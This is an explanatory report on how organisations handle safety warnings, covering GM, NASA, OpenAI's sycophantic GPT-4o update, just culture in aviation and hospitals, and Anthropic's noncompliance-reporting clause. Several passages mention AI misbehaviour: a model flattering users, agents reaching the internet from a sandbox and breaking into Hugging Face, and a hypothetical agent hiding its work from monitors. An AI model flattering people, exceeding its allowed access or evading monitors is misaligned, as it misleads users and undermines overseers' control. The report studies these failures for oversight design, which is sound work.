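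The finding about top executives is less certain than the rest. Valukas's law firm, Jenner & Block, already worked for GM, and his conclusion suited the executives who had hired it. General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014) stressed that he had found no cover-up and announced that 15 employees had left the company. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) accused him of leaving out material showing that senior management regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the critics are right, executives had enough information to see the danger and failed to act. Valukas had access to GM's documents and top executives' hard drives, which is better evidence than most outsiders get, but an independent investigator could have resolved the question more convincingly.

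### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Sometimes a warning reaches decision-makers, but they give it too little weight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes to the model's training, including a reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

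Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automated tests, tries the model on a small number of users, and has experienced employees talk to it at length to judge whether it behaves well. For one update, the automated tests looked good and the users liked the model, but some of these employees reported that it "felt" slightly off. Their remarks were the only reason to hold the update back, and OpenAI released it. It later called this "the wrong call".

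The testers had worried mainly about tone and style, and had not named sycophancy as the problem. Other staff had discussed that risk for some time, and researchers were studying related questions such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the people deciding had to weigh a vague warning against favourable figures. Challenger's engineers faced a similar difficulty. They believed that cold weather was dangerous for the O-rings but lacked the numbers to prove it, and managers decided to launch.

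Companies measure users' reactions partly because experts' impressions are often wrong, so OpenAI should not always trust its testers. OpenAI has not said how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. The more often they had, the weaker the evidence their unease provided about this one. OpenAI's account also does not make clear who made the decision or whether the chief executive had heard about the testers' remarks.

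OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was human judgement and the measurements looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to employees' hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI had promised to change its training and give users more ways to provide feedback.

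OpenAI's promise to let human judgement stop a release addresses the actual failure most directly. Its value depends on whether OpenAI keeps it when test users like a release and employees can't say exactly what is wrong.

### What separates a good filter from a bad one

Leaders can't read everything, so someone must decide what they see. The shuttle programme listed 5,396 hazards, and an executive who spent five minutes on each would need about eleven working weeks to go through them. Most alarms that managers stop are probably mistaken or minor, and a direct line to leadership would soon become useless if employees used it for every worry.

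A good filter sorts problems by how bad they could be and how little people understand them. After Challenger, NASA began to separate problems within its experience, which it called "in-family", from new ones, so that the new ones would get more attention. Foam strikes came to count as familiar and therefore got less attention. When a large piece of foam hit a booster rocket in October 2002, managers recorded it at a lower level of concern than earlier foam losses from the same part of the tank. GM made a similar mistake when its engineers classed the stalling as an annoyance before they understood what else the switch controlled.

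It also matters who sorts the findings. NASA had chosen Linda Ham to manage launch preparations for the next shuttle mission, which a serious foam problem would have delayed. That gave her a reason to prefer the reassuring answer, whether or not she consciously put the schedule first. The investigators recommended a separate engineering authority that would decide what counted as an anomaly and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises leadership, is less independent than that. Independence also has drawbacks, because people outside a project understand it less well, and the investigators warned that a more complicated organisation can fail in new ways.

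Anyone who shortens a report should keep its main doubt and any disagreement along with the conclusion. McCormack could have said "No danger found, but the model was far outside its tested range" in a few seconds. Managers who reject a warning should also tell the sender what they decided and why. With such a reply, Rocha's team could have learned that nobody had properly answered its request, and asked again.

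Leaders can check how well managers filter reports by reading a random sample of those held back and comparing rejected warnings with what happened later. OpenAI already rechecks a sample of the agent activity that its classifiers pass as harmless. A company could do the same with employees' concerns by recording each one it overruled before a release. After twenty releases, it would know whether its testers' concerns were usually justified.

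## Just culture in aviation and medicine

Rodney Rocha hesitated to press a warning about damage he had not caused. An employee who caused the problem has a stronger reason to keep quiet, because their own report may be the only evidence against them. If an engineer at an AI company leaves a test connected to the internet and nobody notices any harm, the company may learn of it only if the engineer reports it. Airlines and hospitals also depend on staff to report their own mistakes, and many have tried to encourage this with a just culture, a rule that people are not punished for honest mistakes they report but are punished for reckless or malicious acts.

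### Where just culture draws the line

In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described a just culture as "an atmosphere of trust" in which an organisation encourages, and even rewards, people who provide important safety information. He added that they must be clear about the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

A just culture excuses slips but still punishes acts such as sabotage or working drunk. Reason thought a no-blame culture, which would excuse them all, was neither feasible nor desirable. Colleagues who saw offenders go unpunished would stop believing that the system was fair. Reason guessed, from experience rather than a count, that 90% or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame, so the two cultures would treat most people alike.

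David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into American health care, sorts behaviour into three kinds (*In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, PSNet interview, 2007). Hospitals such as those of the University of Maryland Medical System console staff for the first kind, coach them for the second and discipline them for the third.

| Behaviour | What the person does | Hospital example | Response |
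|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Does something they did not mean to do | An anaesthetist picks up the wrong one of two similar vials | Console the person and fix the cause |
| At-risk behaviour | Takes a shortcut, believing it is safe or justified | A nurse skips an identity check because she knows the patient | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | Consciously takes a serious risk without justification | A surgeon operates without scrubbing in | Discipline the person |

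The line between at-risk and reckless behaviour depends partly on what colleagues accept. Marx estimated that doctors on their rounds follow hand-washing rules about half the time, and nobody disciplines them, though an outsider might call this reckless. He also thinks breaking a rule is sometimes right, because no rule fits every patient. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), he listed four categories of behaviour in 2001, including negligence and knowing violations, and five in 2019.

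Marx argues more firmly that managers should judge the choice and not its result. Suppose skipping a check before surgery leads to an operation on the wrong part of the body once in 10,000 times. If 100 surgeons each skip it 100 times, on average one patient will have the wrong part operated on. A hospital that punishes only that patient's surgeon is punishing the surgeon for bad luck, since the other 99 took the same risk. Marx found that hospitals often did this, and some in Minnesota described their culture to him as "no harm, no foul".

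Reason recommended a substitution test, devised by Neil Johnston, for deciding whether someone deserves blame. The test is to imagine replacing the person with someone of similar qualifications and experience who sees only what the person could see at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blaming the person achieves nothing and distracts from faults in the system. Reason also suggested asking colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same mistake.

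Failing the test does not prove that a worker is to blame. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in Britain, and a properly trained technician would have wired the signal box differently. But the technician who made the error was largely self-taught and had little supervision, so Reason attributed it mainly to the railway's management.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objected that nobody can draw the line in advance, because words such as "negligence" require a judgement about what is normal or prudent. He thought the important question was who makes that judgement. A 2003 European directive required governments not to prosecute people for incidents they reported, except for gross negligence, but left each country's courts to decide what counted as gross negligence.

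Dekker argued that the threat of prosecution discourages people from reporting errors, not from making them. He cited a 50% fall in incident reports after prosecutors charged Dutch air traffic controllers over a near miss. The figure comes from an article in the magazine *The Controller*, and a fall in one country could have other causes. In New Zealand, pilots began disabling their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors obtained a recording from a fatal crash.

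Dekker still wanted people to account for what happened and help to fix it, with colleagues who understand the work involved in judging them. He is right that a line such as "gross negligence" leaves a lot to the discretion of whoever applies it. But an organisation can narrow that discretion by writing conditions that are easy to check, as American aviation has done.

### How aviation treats someone who reports

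The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to an agency with no power over them, so NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which receives the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can report it to NASA on a form. NASA says its analysts are active and retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics. They can contact the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the pilot's name, stamped as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA has promised not to ask for reports and, with narrow exceptions, may not use them as evidence.

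The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, perhaps from an air traffic controller. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
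- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

These conditions are stricter than Marx's principle. If two pilots make the same slip and only one causes an accident, that pilot cannot use the waiver but the other can. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. The system therefore protects people who report near misses and minor violations much better than it protects people who have caused serious harm.

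Airlines can also run their own programmes under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). A committee reviews each report, with one member from the company, one from the FAA and usually one from the employees' union. The members try to agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about it, such as retraining the employee. If they can't agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

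The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, and the airline generally cannot use the report to discipline them. The committee excludes reckless and intentional violations. It also excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, and in those cases both the FAA and the airline may use the report against its author. An airline may also discipline an employee based on evidence it obtained independently of the report.

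British Airways adopted a comparable rule for its flight crews without leaving the decision to a committee. Reason quotes the company's promise that it would not normally discipline employees for incidents they reported, unless they had taken a risk that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training would have taken. This standard is close to a substitution test. The airline also checked flight recorders for unusual events, and if one was serious, a union representative discussed it with the crew without telling management who they were.

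Regulation 376/2014 gives this protection the force of law in the European Union. It defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line workers and others for conduct in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff because of what someone has reported. The web page *European Union Regulations* quotes the exceptions, which cover wilful misconduct and a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that also amounts to a profound failure of professional responsibility.

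The *European Just Culture Declaration* notes that the regulation requires aviation organisations to write internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Member states must also name a body to which employees can complain if an employer breaks the rules. After five years, the European Commission found that organisations were submitting more reports, and more complete ones, but had struggled to put the just-culture provisions into practice. Reporting can therefore increase before the protections work well, perhaps because the regulation also made some reports compulsory.

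### What a rising number of reports means

Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, found in the 1990s that error counts can be misleading. She surveyed staff in eight hospital units and compared their answers with the number of medication errors that researchers had detected in each. The better-led units had more detected errors, the opposite of what she had expected. An observer who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results then visited the units and found that staff in some spoke openly about mistakes, while staff in others feared punishment. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to reveal errors, rather than making more of them.

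Amy Edmondson developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes or disagree without humiliation or punishment. It differs from a just culture, which concerns how the organisation treats people after an error. An engineer may trust that the company won't dismiss her for a mistake and still stay silent because she expects her colleagues to laugh at her.

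Edmondson's study was small, and nobody knew how many errors each unit actually made, so she could not rule out that the better-led units made more. But a hypothetical example shows why her explanation is plausible. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors in a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 10 and reports 20%. Management sees 16 errors in the first unit and 2 in the second, so the first looks eight times worse even though it made only twice as many. The first unit also has fewer unreported errors, 4 compared with 8.

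If staff in the second unit came to trust their managers and also reported 80%, its count would rise from 2 to 8 with no change in care. A manager who rewards low counts would penalise that trust.

A manager needs a second source of evidence to tell whether a unit has more reports because it makes more errors or because its staff report more of them. A reviewer might search a sample of the first unit's patient records and find 10 errors, 8 of which staff had already reported. That suggests a reporting rate of 80%, so the unit's 16 reports imply about 20 errors. The estimate is reliable only if the reviewer is equally likely to find reported and unreported errors. Reported errors probably leave more traces in the records, so the true number is probably higher than 20.

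The seriousness of reports can also help show whether a rise in their number means that flying has become more dangerous. At British Airways, the number of safety reports from flight crews more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, but reports that the airline classed as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. If flying had become more dangerous, serious reports should have risen too. However, the airline classified the reports itself, and Reason gives no comparison with an airline that lacked the programme.

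ASRS reports also rose, from about 400 a month at first to more than 2,000 a month by 1995. The increase is good evidence that pilots trusted NASA, but it doesn't by itself show that flying became safer. Reason describes a Swedish workplace study in which a reporting scheme produced more suggestions for improvement but no significant fall in accidents. After workers were trained to recognise incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before.

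### The evidence from hospitals

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, which urged hospitals to look for the causes of errors in their systems instead of blaming individuals. Hospitals set up reporting schemes and, partly under Marx's influence, rules for deciding when discipline was fair. In Britain, a guide for National Health Service (NHS) managers (EPUT, an NHS trust in Essex, has released a copy) first asks whether the person intended harm, and later whether the normal procedure was workable and in routine use. Managers must apply the questions to each action separately.

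Front-line staff may not report problems because they fear punishment and doubt that a report will change anything, according to the 2023 survey paper *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture*. After an event, people may also disagree about what was fair. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* notes that professions differ over what behaviour is acceptable, and that knowing how badly an event ended biases judgements of those involved.

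Dekker describes an anaesthetist who meant to reverse a patient's paralysis during an operation but picked up the wrong vial and gave more of the paralysing drug. The two vials lay side by side in a drawer and had the same yellow labels and caps. The patient was not harmed. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and knew the danger, but none of them had spoken out. A promise not to punish them might have helped, but perhaps they kept quiet partly because they had come to accept the vials as part of the job.

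Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England, tried a more ambitious change by adopting what Dekker calls a restorative just culture. Managers ask who has been hurt, what those people need and who should provide it, whereas a retributive just culture decides which side of a line an act falls on. Dekker's chapter *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* criticises the retributive kind because it leaves staff relying on someone else to recognise a wilful violation. After the change, Mersey Care suspended and dismissed fewer people, and staff reported more adverse events. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the evaluation had no comparison group and Dekker, whose ideas the trust was applying, was one of the evaluators.

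The evidence from broader reviews is less certain. *Adverse event reporting and patient safety*, a favourable 2025 review, says a just culture can raise reporting but calls for standard ways to measure such programmes. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a 2026 systematic review, covered 44 studies, none of which followed staff over time to measure how an organisation's response to incidents affected how many incidents or near misses they reported.

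Many hospital studies instead ask people about their attitudes. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023), in *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, interviewed 20 doctors, medical students and managers at one NHS trust and observed five meetings. Such studies can show why people hesitate to report errors, but not how many errors they hide. Managers' descriptions are also unreliable. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes hospitals that are quick to claim they have a just culture, even though direct observation shows otherwise.

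The case for just culture therefore rests mostly on a plausible mechanism, the aviation figures and the harm that punishment appears to do, not on a proven reduction in accidents.

### An engineer reports an open sandbox

Suppose an engineer at an AI company sets up a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to test a model's hacking ability. She copies the settings from an earlier test and doesn't notice that they allow internet access. The company requires a colleague to check the settings, but her team usually skips this for repeat tests, and so does she. The next morning she finds that the model's agents have been contacting outside websites for nine hours. She stops the test and reports it.

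She did two things wrong, and a manager should judge them separately. Copying the faulty settings was a human error, because she never meant to open the connection. To apply the substitution test, the company could show the same settings to five engineers with similar experience, without telling them what happened. If four miss the problem, the settings are more at fault than she is. If all five spot it, the manager should ask whether anyone had trained her to look for it.

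The employee knowingly skipped the second check, so the manager should next ask whether the procedure was workable and whether anyone followed it. Since the whole team skipped it, this is at-risk behaviour, and coaching her alone would not stop the others from skipping it. The company could change the software so that a test can't start until a second person approves the settings.

If she had instead noticed the connections at midnight and let the test run because she had a deadline, that would be reckless, and reporting it in the morning wouldn't make it an honest mistake. A company might still reduce the penalty, since an employee who expects full punishment even if she confesses has little reason to do so.

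The judgement of her conduct should not depend on whether the agents read a few web pages or broke into a hospital. In practice it would depend on this heavily, because a hospital break-in might bring lawsuits and press coverage, and executives would want to show that they had acted. The company would therefore need to settle its rule before the incident.

### Whether the rule would work at AI companies

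Some AI researchers have proposed borrowing from aviation. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends Dekker's just culture to organisations responsible for AI systems. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes "anonymous, no-fault" incident reporting modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). But pilots who report to ASRS give NASA their names, and its waiver of penalties excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents.

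Full anonymity would also have drawbacks. Reason cites practitioners' warnings that analysts cannot question an anonymous reporter and that managers may dismiss the report as a troublemaker's work. NASA avoids both problems by learning the reporter's name and then deleting it.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers report incidents and near misses to governments, and share safety information with other developers that do the same. This external reporting would still depend on employees telling the company first, so a rule for treating those employees fairly would support it.

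AI companies can protect engineers who report problems even without a licensing body. The FAA can encourage pilots to report by waiving penalties it would otherwise impose, but AI engineers need no licence, and for most of them the main threat is losing their job. An employer can promise not to dismiss people for reporting, as British Airways did. It can also withdraw that promise, whereas European airlines must keep their protections because the law requires them. An AI company also cannot promise that a court won't demand an engineer's report, and California's suit against OpenAI gives staff there a reason to think about that before they write anything down.

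An AI company also often holds more evidence about its employees than an airline does, since its systems may record who changed a setting and when. A promise not to use an engineer's report against her would mean little if her manager could find the same facts in a log. The company would do better to copy the ASRS waiver, which removes the penalty even when the FAA learns of the violation from another source. By comparing employees' reports with what monitors and logs reveal, the company could also estimate how many mistakes go unreported.

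Finding a neutral recipient is harder. Reason recommended separating those who receive reports from those who can punish, and suggested universities as one possible outside recipient. OpenAI's invited assessors cannot easily receive reports as NASA does, because they must tell OpenAI when an employee contacts them without its approval. A safety department inside the company could work if staff believed it was independent of the managers running the tests, as British Airways' department tried to be. Airlines can also give a union and the regulator seats on the committee that judges reports, but AI companies generally have neither.

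AI companies also have fewer people and events than aviation, which makes reports harder to anonymize and patterns harder to find. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands by removing the date, flight number and airline. If only four people could have set up a particular sandbox, colleagues have a one-in-four chance of guessing the right person even with the name removed. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that public AI incident databases mix events from many industries and lack the specialist investigators that aviation has. Near misses usually outnumber incidents, though, so judging by the number of incidents OpenAI found in its old records, a single company may have enough near misses to study.

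Even if people file reports, secrecy between teams could keep the lessons from spreading. Much of the benefit of incident reporting in aviation comes from circulating lessons, and NASA's newsletter on ASRS reports had an estimated readership of more than 100,000 in the 1990s. AI companies often restrict what one team can learn about another's unreleased models, but a notice could be useful without identifying the model. A two-sentence warning from the OpenAI team that first saw the agents' message board might have helped the people who handled the server failure in July. Emergencies would still need a faster channel, because a 10-day reporting window like ASRS's would have been far too slow for the Hugging Face attack.

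Just culture is least useful when a report concerns leadership. It was designed mainly for people who admit their own mistakes, such as pilots or nurses. An engineer who reports that the chief executive ignored a failed safety test is accusing the person who has the final say over discipline. A rule that forgives honest errors would not protect her, and executives could use it to excuse themselves by calling a decision to ignore a warning an honest misjudgement. In principle, Marx's distinction rules out that excuse, because anyone who consciously disregards a serious and unjustifiable risk is reckless, whatever their rank. But somebody other than the executives, most plausibly the board, has to apply it. The engineer would also need separate protection against retaliation.

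Reason and more recent critics disagree about how far a company can deliberately build such a culture. Reason thought managers could engineer it through practices such as forms that are easy to fill in, quick feedback and fair discipline, and that shared values would follow. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters for AI, warns against treating culture as something an organisation can install like an operating system. A culture can make it legitimate for a junior person to question a senior one or refuse to proceed, but the junior person still has to do so.

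Both views are compatible with starting from a written rule, which is the part a company can change first. Whether staff believe the rule will depend on what happens to the first engineer whose honest mistake turns out to be expensive. Aviation specialists quoted by Reason say that punishing one person who files a report could be enough to stop useful reports.

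## Noncompliance-reporting clauses in AI safety policies

Several AI companies' safety frameworks include a noncompliance-reporting clause, which gives staff a way to report that the company is breaking its own framework. The clause usually also names who receives the reports and promises not to punish the reporter. An engineer who reports that executives ignored a failed safety test, for example, needs someone who will investigate her bosses and some assurance that she will keep her job.

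A noncompliance-reporting clause covers only breaches of the company's safety framework, so even a strict one can miss a serious finding that breaks no rule. Anthropic's clause is among the strongest that outside researchers have graded. It is also the easiest to track over time, because Anthropic publishes old versions and a log of changes.

### How Anthropic's clause works

Anthropic's current clause is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Staff can report noncompliance, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, record the report and its findings, and protect the reporter from retaliation.

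Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on all noncompliance reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If Anthropic determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It can choose whether to tell the public as well.

The people who investigate therefore decide which reports reach the directors quickly. Suppose an employee reports that a team released a model without a review that she thinks the policy requires. If the investigator concludes that the review was optional, the directors will hear about her report only in the next quarterly update. That could be three months away, or about six weeks on average if reports arrive evenly through the year. A serious incident can happen in less time than that, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

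The quarterly update may still be the most useful part of the clause, because it includes reports that executives rejected. A director who sees that three people have complained about the same team can ask why none succeeded. The update's usefulness depends largely on how detailed it is, and the policy does not specify who writes it or what it must contain.

Anthropic sets out the procedure in a separate document, first published in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for better protection of insiders at AI companies, gave an early reading of it in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff who want to stay anonymous report through NAVEX, an outside company whose reporting software many employers use. Hotlines of this kind usually give the reporter a password, so investigators can ask her questions without learning who she is. That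 removes one of the drawbacks of anonymity that Reason described in aviation, but a password can't hide her identity when only two or three people could have known about the breach.

AIWI could not establish how far Anthropic's promise against retaliation is legally binding. Anthropic's document describes internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected, and AIWI wanted to know which law protects them. If the protection rests only on Anthropic's own promise, Anthropic could withdraw it.

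AIWI cites American figures on people who reported financial misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2021, 75% of those whose cases succeeded had first reported inside their company, but people who had reported internally first made up 95% of the documented retaliation cases. If the two groups were comparable, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. They probably aren't, since the 75% figure covers only successful cases. An employer also can't punish someone it doesn't know has reported. Still, the figures suggest why an employee might want more than a promise of protection before reporting internally.

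### How the clause has changed

Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised a way to report that officer's own conduct to one or more directors. Under the December 2025 document, such reports went to Anthropic's president.

Anthropic rewrote the whole framework in February 2026 and revised the reporting procedure at the same time. It released the revised procedure to staff that month and published it on March 24, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

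An employee who notices something odd often won't know whether the policy forbids it, and a formal report may feel like an accusation, so an informal question is easier to ask. But if the person who answers says that no rule applies, she will probably drop the matter, and the board may never hear of it unless its quarterly update also covers informal questions.

Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its full Risk Reports with all staff who hold its regular clearance. It now promises them only a lightly redacted version and guarantees the full text to a smaller group. Anthropic explained that some of the material is sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows. That is a reasonable concern, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice a breach by comparing the full report with what they have seen at work. Anthropic must seek outside review of a report on its most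 capable models if the public version omits too much to judge the risk, and it relies partly on employees who have read the full text to object to such omissions.

### A skipped evaluation

A skipped evaluation used to be easy to prove because an employee could check the dates. The October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to assess its models comprehensively after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after six months of further refinement.

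Anthropic found breaches of this kind when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed tests, and began to track the missing techniques.

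It was easier to prove that some tests were late than that others were weak, but the weak tests could have mattered more, because a test that elicits too little of a model's capabilities can make a dangerous model look safe. A noncompliance-reporting clause works best for breaches that anyone can check, which aren't necessarily the serious ones.

Version 3.4 sets a timetable for Risk Reports but not for evaluations. Each report must document tests of the capabilities and alignment of every model it covers, where alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. An employee could report Anthropic for publishing a Risk Report without any such tests, but would find it harder to object if a team dropped one particular test, because Anthropic no longer lists the tests in advance. The company argues that it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed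 a threshold. In 2024 it made a similar argument, that its best tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

Flexibility about which tests to run probably makes scientific sense, since a fixed list would soon be out of date. But it means an employee who thinks a test was essential has to argue about evidence, and the officer who receives her report is also responsible for interpreting the policy.

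### A frightening discovery that breaks no rule

Suppose an agent working inside Anthropic starts hiding parts of its work from the company's monitors in a way nobody had predicted. This discovery does not mean Anthropic has broken its policy, so the employee who notices it has no noncompliance to report.

She has other channels. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a set of pages about its safety practices, lists an emergency alert system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Anthropic promises confidentiality and no retaliation to staff who raise concerns through any of its channels. But the only reports that the Responsible Scaling Policy guarantees the board will hear about are noncompliance reports. A message on the forum might reach the directors sooner if an executive took it seriously, or it might never reach them.

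The discovery could later trigger Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing a risk analysis, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself determines that the model poses significant new risks. An employee who thinks Anthropic should have made that determination a month ago cannot point to a missed deadline.

A similar gap exists for some dangers that Anthropic does test for. In the clause, Anthropic promises a channel for reports about "this policy", meaning the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic covers hacking and harmful manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet California's SB-53 and other laws. AIWI noted in December 2025 that Anthropic had other internal policies on breaches of law but had not published them.

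According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, and Anthropic's framework for that law is its compliance document. But the reporting procedure that outsiders can read protects people who report breaches of Anthropic's voluntary policy. Employees who report breaches of the legally binding compliance document must rely on procedures that outsiders have had less chance to examine, including the internal channel that California requires.

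Under Amazon's framework, when an evaluation shows that a model has exceeded a critical threshold, the team that ran it must report the result to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, whether or not anyone alleges a breach. But this duty applies only to the capabilities that Amazon already tests for, and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies at 10% or less on having a process to identify new kinds of risk.

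Anthropic could treat serious findings the same way as policy breaches and include them in the quarterly update to the board. It would then have many more reports to sort, but that seems worthwhile if the board would otherwise hear about a late evaluation and not about an agent that hides its work.

### A breach by the officer who receives reports

AIWI identified Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer in December 2025. The officer approves releases, so an employee who reports that a release broke the policy may be complaining about the person who approved it.

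Stelling and colleagues asked whether the officer described in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy belongs, in the terms of the Three Lines Model, with the people who make decisions or with those who challenge them. This is still unclear in version 3.4, which lists duties of both kinds.

Anthropic has addressed part of the problem. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one of its recipients must now be a director, and staff can always choose to report to an executive outside the officer's chain of command. But the policy doesn't require the director to be independent of management. In December 2025, reports about the officer went to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is a director and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. She may well handle such reports fairly, but an employee deciding whether to send one can't know that in advance.

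The policy has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive, who decides jointly with the officer whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the employee believes both of them approved a misleading assessment, her report concerns the officer and must go to a director, but under the clause that director could be another executive. If she accuses only the chief executive, the clause does not guarantee that any director will receive her report. The board would hear of it in the quarterly update, or promptly if the investigators, who would presumably work for the chief executive, confirmed a material safety risk.

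Anthropic could close most of this gap by naming a non-executive director, or a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to receive reports about any senior executive. The trustees already receive regular briefings.

### A concern held by a contractor

In the clause, Anthropic promises a reporting process for "Anthropic staff". AIWI found that Anthropic wrote its December 2025 document for employees and directors. The document also seemed to cover research partners and outside evaluators, but AIWI could not tell how far it extended to them or to the rest of the workforce. A contractor who rates a model's answers might therefore not know whether she can use the channel. She may also have less protection in practice, since a company can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason.

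Contractors can be well placed to see a problem. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 revealed that the company had not applied its bioweapon filters to a large body of contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Apparently the same lapse went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though it still called the risk low.

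If both accounts describe the same lapse, about 400,000 conversations a day ran without the filters. Some contractors might have seen the model answer a question it normally refuses. But to recognise the lapse, they would have had to know that the filters were supposed to be on, and they could easily have assumed that the company had switched them off on purpose for its own testers. A clear reporting channel for contractors would have helped only if someone had recognised the lapse.

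Anthropic's policy requires it either to keep its safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to record noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. Anthropic published the gap after finding it, months after it began. Without this rule, the public might not have learned of it at all.

### What happens when the commitments become less firm

Each of these cases depends on what Anthropic has committed to, and it reduced its commitments in February 2026. Under the earlier policy, it had to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, so an employee who saw such training continue without them had clear grounds for a report. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 of the policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

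Anthropic now commits to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic must then match their standard. To establish noncompliance, an employee who sees training continue with weak safeguards must therefore also show what Anthropic knew about its competitors, and few engineers would have that information.

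Other commitments changed similarly. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap for security and other safeguards, but describes its contents as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic must disclose any goal it misses. An employee could report the company for concealing a missed goal, but not for missing it.

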